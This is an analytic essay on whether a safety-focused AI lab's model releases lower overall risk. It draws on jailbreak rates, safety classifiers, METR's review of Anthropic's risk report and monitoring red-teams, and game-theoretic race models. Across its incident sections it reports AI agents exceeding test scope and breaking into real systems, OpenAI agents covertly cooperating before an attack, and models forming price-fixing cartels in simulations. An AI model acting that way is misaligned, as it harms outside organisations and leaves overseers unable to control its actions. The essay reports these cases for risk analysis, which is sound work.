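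FAR.AI had earlier tested twelve models from five providers, some of them open-weight. Only two old, small models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, complied more often than Gemini 3 Pro. The open-weight models tested therefore refused at least as often as a leading closed model from a company with a safety framework. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, and no test of the original version will show how the retrained one behaves.

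Open-weight models did much worse when testers tried to trick them. In September 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to break its rules. The American models NIST used for comparison complied with 8%. NIST is part of a government that wants American AI to prevail, but bias is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Anthropic similarly found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time.

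On misuse, then, Claude is clearly safer than some of the models it competes with, and OpenAI's recent models are comparable.

### What Anthropic's filters achieved and cost

Refusal training teaches a model which requests to turn down, but people keep finding wordings that get around it. In May 2025 Anthropic added the classifiers described earlier to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with a basic scientific education to make chemical or biological weapons. The classifiers can cut off an answer while the model is still writing it. Anthropic trained them on many artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, so it can revise the list and retrain the classifiers when a new danger appears.

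Anthropic's researchers had published tests of a prototype that January. They attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, and 86% succeeded without the classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the computing required by about 24% and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. In a public contest the next month, four people got past all eight levels of the prototype's defences. The classifiers therefore make an attack much slower and harder, but a skilled and patient attacker may still get through.

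Refusals are a much bigger problem for scientists than for the average customer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when an older Claude model answered the ones it refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Across all of Vals AI's tests, refusals lowered its score by only about a fifth of a percentage point.

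These figures are good evidence that Anthropic accepts a commercial cost for its safeguards. It is harder to know how much harm the safeguards prevent. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei telling a critic that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many of the users involved were dangerous, or whether they would have succeeded with Claude's help and failed without it.

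### Why was the risk low in July?

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It reasoned that the models probably could not do serious harm unnoticed, that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little damage, and that severe misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely. It expected that monitoring and other barriers would probably limit the harm if it was wrong. Anthropic listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

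Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version of the report.

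The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's veto power probably did not soften the review much, since the published version criticises the company on the points that matter most.

This reason for low risk does not support the argument for releasing. If Claude was safe in July because it could not yet do enough damage, a less careful company's equally capable model was safe for the same reason, and using Claude instead added little safety in this respect. The reason will also stop applying as models become more capable, and METR estimates that Anthropic's are improving about twice as fast as they used to. A careful lab needs an advantage in alignment or safeguards that lasts once its models become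 dangerous, and METR did not find good evidence of one.

The available evidence also doesn't show that Anthropic monitors its models much better than OpenAI does. METR's *Updates* describe two similar exercises in 2026. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that two testers had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. The number of flaws found depends on the testers' access and skill, so the exercises don't show which company was better protected.

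### What happened outside the tests

Incidents are less artificial than audits, but companies mostly learn about them by searching their own records. Anthropic found the first three of its four break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

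In all four cases, an outside partner had built the test. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The company first wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later backed away from that letter. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

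A separate incident at AISI is harder to blame on a faulty set-up. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In all of these incidents the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's commercial products, so the incidents are better evidence about the underlying models than about what ordinary customers get.

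OpenAI's agents have done similar things. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal agents communicated and worked together before a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

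The companies run different numbers of agents, search for incidents in different ways and choose what counts as one, so the totals don't show that OpenAI's models are several times as dangerous as Anthropic's. A developer that never looked for incidents would report none. The cases do show that agents from both of the top-ranked companies have broken into real systems despite good audit scores.

### A safer model that more people use

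A model can be safer per task and still do more harm in total if people use it more or it can do more damage when it fails. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security company and gave it small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers presumably chose Claude because it was good at the job, and its training to refuse such requests did not stop them.

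A careful lab's release can lower or raise total harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack, and the only available model helps 30% of them, or 300 people. A careful lab then takes over the market with a model that helps 10%, and half of those it refuses try the older model. The careful lab's model helps 100 people and the older model helps another 135, for a total of 235. But if the careful lab's model is also more capable, and each person it helps does more than 1.65 times as much damage as each person the older model helps, total harm is higher than before.

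Persistence matters as much as capability. If everyone the careful lab refuses then tries the rival, 370 people succeed, more than when the careful lab did not exist, because each attacker now has two chances. A safer lab deters only the people who give up after being refused. The most determined attackers are unlikely to give up, and they can also download an open-weight model. The filters on a leading model matter most while no other model has the same capabilities, but withholding the model during that period would protect against outside misuse at least as well.

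The argument works better for accidents. A customer who wants a coding agent to fix a program has no wish for one that deletes files or lies about its tests, and won't go looking for one. If that customer buys a better-behaved model, the harm falls without anyone trying to get around it. (Whether labs respond to safer models by moving faster is a question for formal models of races.)

But Anthropic's newer models have become more capable without becoming clearly better behaved. In June 2026, Anthropic said Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to the less capable Opus 4.8 on its alignment tests. In September, it reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5.1, although that model was its best so far at resisting hidden instructions planted in the material it reads. NeuronFeed reported that Andon Labs, an outside tester, found that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels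 in 9 of 12 simulated business runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, the difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest improvement.

If a model's rate of serious failures halves while its use grows tenfold, the number of failures rises fivefold. Some of the added use is work that other models would have done, perhaps less safely, but some is work that nobody would have given to an AI before. The US government has not always accepted that safeguards offset the risks of greater capability. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commerce Department ordered Fable 5's suspension on national security grounds within days of its release, even though the public version had Anthropic's filters. Later versions have since gone on sale.

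Audits and misuse tests also leave out harm from uses the developer permits. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Anthropic had earlier given up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. When interviewers pressed Amodei about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

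## What do mathematical models of AI races predict?

The break-even calculation used an assumed figure for how much one more competitor raises everyone's risk. Researchers try to derive that figure from formal models of races, in which each developer chooses how much safety to give up to win while its rivals face the same temptation. They solve these models by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no competitor can do better by changing only its own. In most of the models, an extra competitor makes the race more dangerous. But most also treat all competitors as equally careful, so they don't directly cover a lab that joins because it is safer than the rest.

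### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, so when *μ* is high, winning depends much more on capability than on low safety. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

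Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But with *n* teams, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now faces *ε* more risk. These effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win, and lowering its own safety level adds risk only if it wins.

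Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities adds danger because teams can then judge when a risk is worth taking. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster. With more teams, the second team is more likely to be close behind the leader.

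When teams know only their own capability, however, adding teams can lower the risk, because the weak teams take the risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. If *μ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

Racing also lowers the teams' own expected payoffs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, notes that a disaster gives every firm a payoff of zero. When three teams race with no information, each can expect 22% of the value of winning, compared with 33% if all three had stayed fully safe.

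Armstrong and colleagues' equations can also describe a race in which one team is more careful than the others, though they did not study this case. Suppose that a third team, which always chooses full safety, joins two others, and that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the original two would take no risks by themselves. The careful team reduces their chances of winning, so they lower their safety to about 0.77, and the overall risk rises from zero to about 18%. An ordinary third team would have raised it to 33%. The race is more dangerous with *μ* = 1, because cutting corners matters more. The careful team then wins less than 4% of the time, and the risk is about 50% with or without it.

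### Races with many rounds

Real developers make safety decisions repeatedly and can react to each other. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled this as a game in which two developers choose in every round whether to follow safety precautions. In their standard example, precautions cost 1 unit a round, and a developer that ignores them works 1.5 times as fast. The market pays 4 units a round, which the developers share in proportion to their speed. If nobody detects the unsafe work, a developer earns the following each round:

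| Own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A developer therefore earns more by ignoring precautions, whatever its rival does. The first developer to finish also wins a prize of 10,000 units. But a developer that always ignores precautions loses everything with probability *p*.

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the payments along the way. Two safe developers each get half the prize. Two unsafe developers also get half each, and they get it *v* times as quickly, but they lose it with probability *p*. Both developers are therefore better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe, provided *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*.

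But when a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe one takes the whole prize. Against one rival of each kind, a safe developer collects half a prize in total and an unsafe one collects one and a half. Han and colleagues assume that developers copy whichever strategy earns more, so safety spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). With *v* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When *p* is between them, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, yet developers drift towards ignoring precautions.

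Below 33%, Han and colleagues count the faster, unsafe race as the better outcome and warn that regulation would do harm. They found the same results when the racers share the setback. However, their measure of welfare covers only the racers, and including harm to the public would lower the threshold.

The outcome depends heavily on the length of the race. At a 60% risk, unsafe developers take over in a short race, while safe ones do better in a very long race because the prize is too distant to sustain the unsafe ones. Han and colleagues also added developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move. In short races, adding these developers left the thresholds unchanged, which is discouraging for a lab that hopes to encourage its rivals to be safe by staying safe as long as they do.

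In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) got a more hopeful result by changing which developers compete with each other. When a few developers had many competitors and most had few, unsafe behaviour fell in nearly all the conditions they simulated. It hardly changed when all developers had the same number of competitors. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through the minority with many competitors. But they simulated populations of at least 100 developers, whereas only a handful of companies are at the AI frontier. Those companies all compete with each other, which is closer to the case where every developer had the same number of competitors and safety improved little.

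### When competitors draw level

The revenue a careful lab earns from releases works rather like a subsidy, since it lets the lab buy more computing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied how subsidies affect safety. Each developer in their model buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance, and a given level of safety may take more computing as performance rises. They solved the model numerically for many combinations of inputs, so their findings are patterns in those results and have not been proven in general.

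Suppose one developer is better than its rival at turning computing power into performance. If safety gets much more expensive as performance rises, subsidizing the weaker developer brings the two level, and both then cut safety to compete. The same subsidy does less damage if it goes to the stronger developer, which can use its lead to spend more on safety. If the cost of safety rises very steeply with performance, giving no subsidy is better still. If it rises little or not at all, closing the gap can help, because evenly matched developers keep investing in safety.

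If a subsidy makes computing so cheap for one developer that no other can compete, that developer no longer has to concentrate on performance, and the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%. Smaller subsidies to the same developer can lower safety.

Jensen and colleagues also asked whether it helps to support the more careful developer, which they defined as the one that believes safety is harder to achieve. This is close to the question a careful lab faces. Supporting the careful developer is the better choice if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If the developer is only somewhat more careful than its rival, supporting it often makes the outcome less safe. The result for a much more careful developer does not hold if every developer can cause a disaster independently.

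Jensen and colleagues got an even less intuitive result when they defined the careful developer as the one that would lose more in a disaster. Under many conditions, it was then better to subsidise the less careful developer, because a reckless developer that falls behind cuts a lot of safety to catch up, while a careful one cuts much less. The developers in this model value safety only because a disaster would cost them money. Jensen and colleagues note that an agent that cared purely about safety would behave differently, but a company that needs to sell its models doesn't care purely about safety either.

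### The value of one more month

The most detailed recent model is in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University. The paper models several labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research, and customers. The safety share is fixed at 5%, and each lab chooses its capabilities share. At a capabilities share of 50%, the takeoff takes 18 months.

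The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, if it hasn't occurred yet. Gan defines it as

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed of progress] × e^(−*S*),

where *F* is capability and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. The term *h* is the danger of having a model of a given capability at all, and *k* is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Both rise with capability. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to 75%.

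Slower research gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to the risks of each level for longer. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay.

At the end of the takeoff, one lab wins half of the industry's value as a commercial prize, and the labs share the rest equally. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% when all three are level. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out everyone's stake.

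To see when a lab would slow down, let *N* be the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *π* the prize's share of the industry's value, and *κ* how strongly arrival dates affect the odds of winning. Suppose one of several evenly matched labs considers arriving a month earlier.

1. The lab's own work carries only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so arriving earlier adds *V*/*N* to the cumulative hazard.
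2. The lab gains *r*, because it receives its payoff a month sooner.
3. Its chance of the prize rises by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². The prize is worth *Nπ* times what the lab expects to receive in total, so this adds *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* to its gain.
4. The lab stops speeding up when *V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives *V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle, since a lab accepts another month of delay only if the month is worth at least that much. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, *κ* at 7.5% and *π* at one half, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for all the labs, nobody gains on anybody else, and the labs jointly count the whole hazard. The hurdle is then only the discount rate, 0.25%. A racing lab therefore turns down months of delay that the industry as a whole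 would accept at a thirty-third of the benefit. (These percentages refer to cumulative hazard. A value of 8.3% means that *H* falls by 0.083.)

| Case | Research share | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
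| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The inputs are illustrative. The 75% risk at full speed comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of *κ* that makes three labs spend half their computing on research. Gan therefore assumes how intense the race is and infers what could explain it. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, and the gap between racing and coordinating shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Below a risk of about 12%, no value of *κ* reproduces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, although those estimates aren't specific to a fast takeoff.

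### One lab slows down

In this model, if one of the three labs alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two lower theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. If one lab cuts its share only to 5%, the risk falls to 65%, compared with 40% if all three did so. Restraint by one lab therefore reduces the risk, but the other two still race.

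The figures for leaving the race (53%) and slowing down (57%) rest on different assumptions, so they don't show that leaving is better. In Gan's main case, the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are, so when one leaves, each remaining lab accounts for more of the danger and has more reason to be cautious. If each lab instead contributes a fixed amount, as in another version Gan considers, the two-lab hurdle is 7.5%, not much below the three-lab one, and the risk after one lab leaves is roughly 56%. A lab that slows almost to a halt has nearly the same effect as one that has left.

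Labs offset part of the benefit of more safety research by speeding up. If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by raising their research share to 75%, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. A common rule with the same safety share would bring the risk down to 4.1%. Labs also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. When it yields 25% more, the risk falls from 75% to 66%, but it would fall to 63% if the labs kept their old speed.

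In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, even without a rule, if they all published their capability findings at once. No lab could get ahead, and each would fully share the danger its research added. This is compatible with the finding by Jensen and colleagues that level competitors cut safety, because competitors in their model can still pull ahead of each other. In practice, labs publish with delays and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. Selling access to a model reveals much less than Gan's scenario requires.

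### What if one lab were safer?

All labs in Gan's model are equally safe, so it shows the effect of adding a competitor, but not of adding a safer one. The model can still be roughly extended to cover that case.

Suppose that the third lab is perfectly safe. Its rivals respond to its speed regardless of its safety, so they still race about as hard as in the ordinary three-lab case. Together they contribute two thirds of that case's cumulative hazard, which gives a risk of about 60%. This is well below the 75% of the ordinary three-lab case, but above the 53% that the two would have faced alone. In the version with a fixed danger per lab, the risk rises only from 56% to about 60%. Even a perfectly safe newcomer raises the risk because any lab can cause the catastrophe, and adding a safe lab does not make its rivals safer. It would do better if finishing first allowed it to stop the others,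 or if customers and researchers moved to it and left its rivals with less computing power.

A lab whose research is less dangerous has less reason to slow down if it considers only its own stake. If its work carried half the usual hazard, its hurdle would double to about 16.5%. In Gan's calibration, labs already work at maximum speed when the hurdle is 10.6%. A lab that also cared about harm to the public would weigh the hazard more heavily and slow down, but slowing down alone would have limited results.

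A new lab's influence on its rivals could change this result. In Gan's main case, three racing labs that each devote 25% of their computing to safety face almost the same risk as two labs that each devote 5%. Adding a third lab would therefore leave the risk roughly unchanged if it led the whole industry to raise its safety share fivefold. The spread of safety frameworks described earlier falls far short of showing a change that large.

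### When a leader waits

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the danger grows or stays the same as the firm moves further above. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

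Under these conditions, a selfish leader may wait. It advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and pauses while the follower races to catch up. Once the firms are level, they wait for safety to catch up if necessary, then advance together as fast as the threshold rises. The leader gives up its advantage because it would lose all its future profits in a disaster. If capabilities are already too far above the threshold, waiting isn't worthwhile and both firms keep racing.

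Whether the firms wait depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low and the firms discount the future enough, they always race when they start level at the threshold. If the danger is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by pausing even against a rival that never stops. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

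Fudenberg and Koh give an example of the middle case, with payoffs measured relative to current profit. Two level firms get 0.40 each if they advance with the threshold and about 0.345 each if they race. If a firm with a small lead slows down and its rival keeps racing after catching up, the leader gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Slowing down therefore lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5% if it has misjudged its rival, while mutual restraint gives each firm about 16% more than mutual racing. This suggests that a lab's stated expectation that its rivals will race regardless may help keep the race going.

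Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. In one version of the model, rivals see a firm's capability only when it deploys an AI system, some time after developing it. A firm can then speed up in secret and build a lead before anyone responds. When the danger is moderate, firms can sustain restraint only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

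This conflicts with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information increases danger. The teams in their model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so information also lets them detect when a rival breaks an understanding and respond. AI companies are more like these firms, since they release several models a year. Jensen and colleagues cite other work that also found public knowledge of capabilities to be safer, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

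### How people play the game

Researchers can test such models on people, but only on a small scale. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished and 338 were included in the analysis. Pairs of players acted as rival companies and chose between safe and unsafe development, with the per-round payoffs from the table for Han and colleagues' game. A safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

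The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But winners could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose the safe option more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Han and colleagues' short-race thresholds of 33% and 78% place the three groups in different zones, so people reacted much less to the danger than the theory suggests.

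The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, but the link with a rival's behaviour was clearer. Among players who had just made a safe choice, the odds of choosing the unsafe option next were 80% to 90% higher if the rival had just chosen it.

The result about falling behind is fragile. When both players had just been safe, each additional step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Players who were losing also faced less risk, since only winners could suffer a setback. The evidence that people respond to unsafe play with unsafe play is stronger,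 though it also came from the exploratory analysis. The experiment also differs from corporate decisions, which are much larger and could lead to a disaster that hurts outsiders.

### Joining, leaving or slowing

These models mostly suggest that joining a race increases risk. The rise from 53% to 75% when a third lab joins Gan's race is an increase of about two fifths, twice what the simplest version of the break-even calculation allows. Its size depends on Gan's inputs, but Armstrong and colleagues also found more danger with more teams in most cases. Joining looks better if the lab can get so far ahead that it no longer feels pressure, or if only the first system matters and the rivals are reckless. A lab that is level with OpenAI and Google, and whose models do about as well as OpenAI's in safety audits, meets neither condition.

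If the lab left the race, its customers, staff and chips would go elsewhere, so leaving would not simply reverse the effect of joining. Gan's model of a two-lab race leaves this out, since the remaining labs' computing stays the same. Jensen and colleagues' results on subsidies give some idea of the effect. If most of the resources went to a rival that was already ahead, it could put more into safety. If they brought two rivals level, and safety was expensive, both would probably cut safety.

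In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone lowers the risk but gives up nearly all its chance of winning the prize. It may lower the risk further if its rivals also fear a disaster and can see what it is doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, a lab helps by convincing rivals that it will stop if they do, which it cannot do if they know it wants the lead regardless of the consequences.

These models mainly cover how fast labs build, with little about selling. Gan's model leaves customer revenue out of a lab's payoff. A lab that builds at full speed but withholds the result is still a full competitor, so it doesn't reduce risk the way leaving the race would. If it also keeps its progress secret, it may make restraint harder for everyone, though it could avoid this by letting outside evaluators report what its AI models can do.

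## Are there workable options between full release and refusal?

Most race models leave out selling, but a real lab can choose who gets its best model, how good a model it sells to everyone else, and what it publishes. In 2026 Anthropic gave its best model only to selected organisations for a time. Critics have urged it to stay a little behind its rivals. Safe Superintelligence set out to build without selling, and some organisations publish safety tests without building frontier models. Each option gives up part of a full release, which helps show which of the argument's premises depend on full release.

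### Letting defenders in first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a scheme that let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing*, lists twelve partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million for open-source security groups. It priced the model at two and a half times what it later charged for the public version. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

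How long the partners' head start lasted depends on whether GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in a link post that AISI found it comparable to Mythos Preview and that anyone could buy it. But Mythos Preview clearly led on other tests. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model builds working attacks, while GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. The launch partners had also used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

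Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open-weight progress had already made such restrictions pointless. That was a few months early, because GLM-5.2, the leading Chinese open-weight model at the time, scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, and its successor did not catch up until around September. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, so little protection remains once such a model catches up.

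Mosk, an economist, compared thirteen Glasswing partners with Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. In the six months after the launch, the partners' published flaws rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 extra flaws per firm per month. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, the rise was only about 40%. That estimate covers just two months and is statistically less certain, but it is the better guide to what restricted access added, because those 26 firms could already buy the best public models.

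Attackers exploited about as many of the Glasswing firms' flaws as before. Publishing more flaws therefore doesn't seem to have helped attackers much, but Mosk also found no sign that the scheme had reduced attacks. Such attacks are rare enough that only a large change would have shown up in six months.

Repairs were much slower than discoveries. In a progress report from 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month from the thirteen firms. If those firms found a quarter of the 10,000, they would need more than five months to disclose their share at that pace, about as long as an open-weight rival took to appear.

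Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, fell further behind. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Almost five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 suspected flaws. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repairs, still under 2%. Garrity, whose employer sells data on vulnerabilities, also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as serious, while the projects' maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

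Glasswing is a weak test of the premise that a lab must release models to stay at the frontier, because Anthropic kept selling its Opus models to everyone. It is a somewhat better test of how much a lab's releases help its rivals, since OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks without being able to buy access to it.

A restricted stage also has to end eventually, and the lab decides when. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. On 9 June it released one, Claude Fable 5, and described the safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release". Classifiers detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to an older model. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak (one that works on nearly any request) in over 1,000 hours, although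 AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Three days after the release, Amazon told the White House about a jailbreak. The US government then barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both from all customers. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only minor flaws that were already known.

Both models later returned, and the division between them continues. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying system, but only vetted security teams and life scientists can use it with fewer safeguards. Anthropic thus moved from restricting a model to restricting what most people can do with it.

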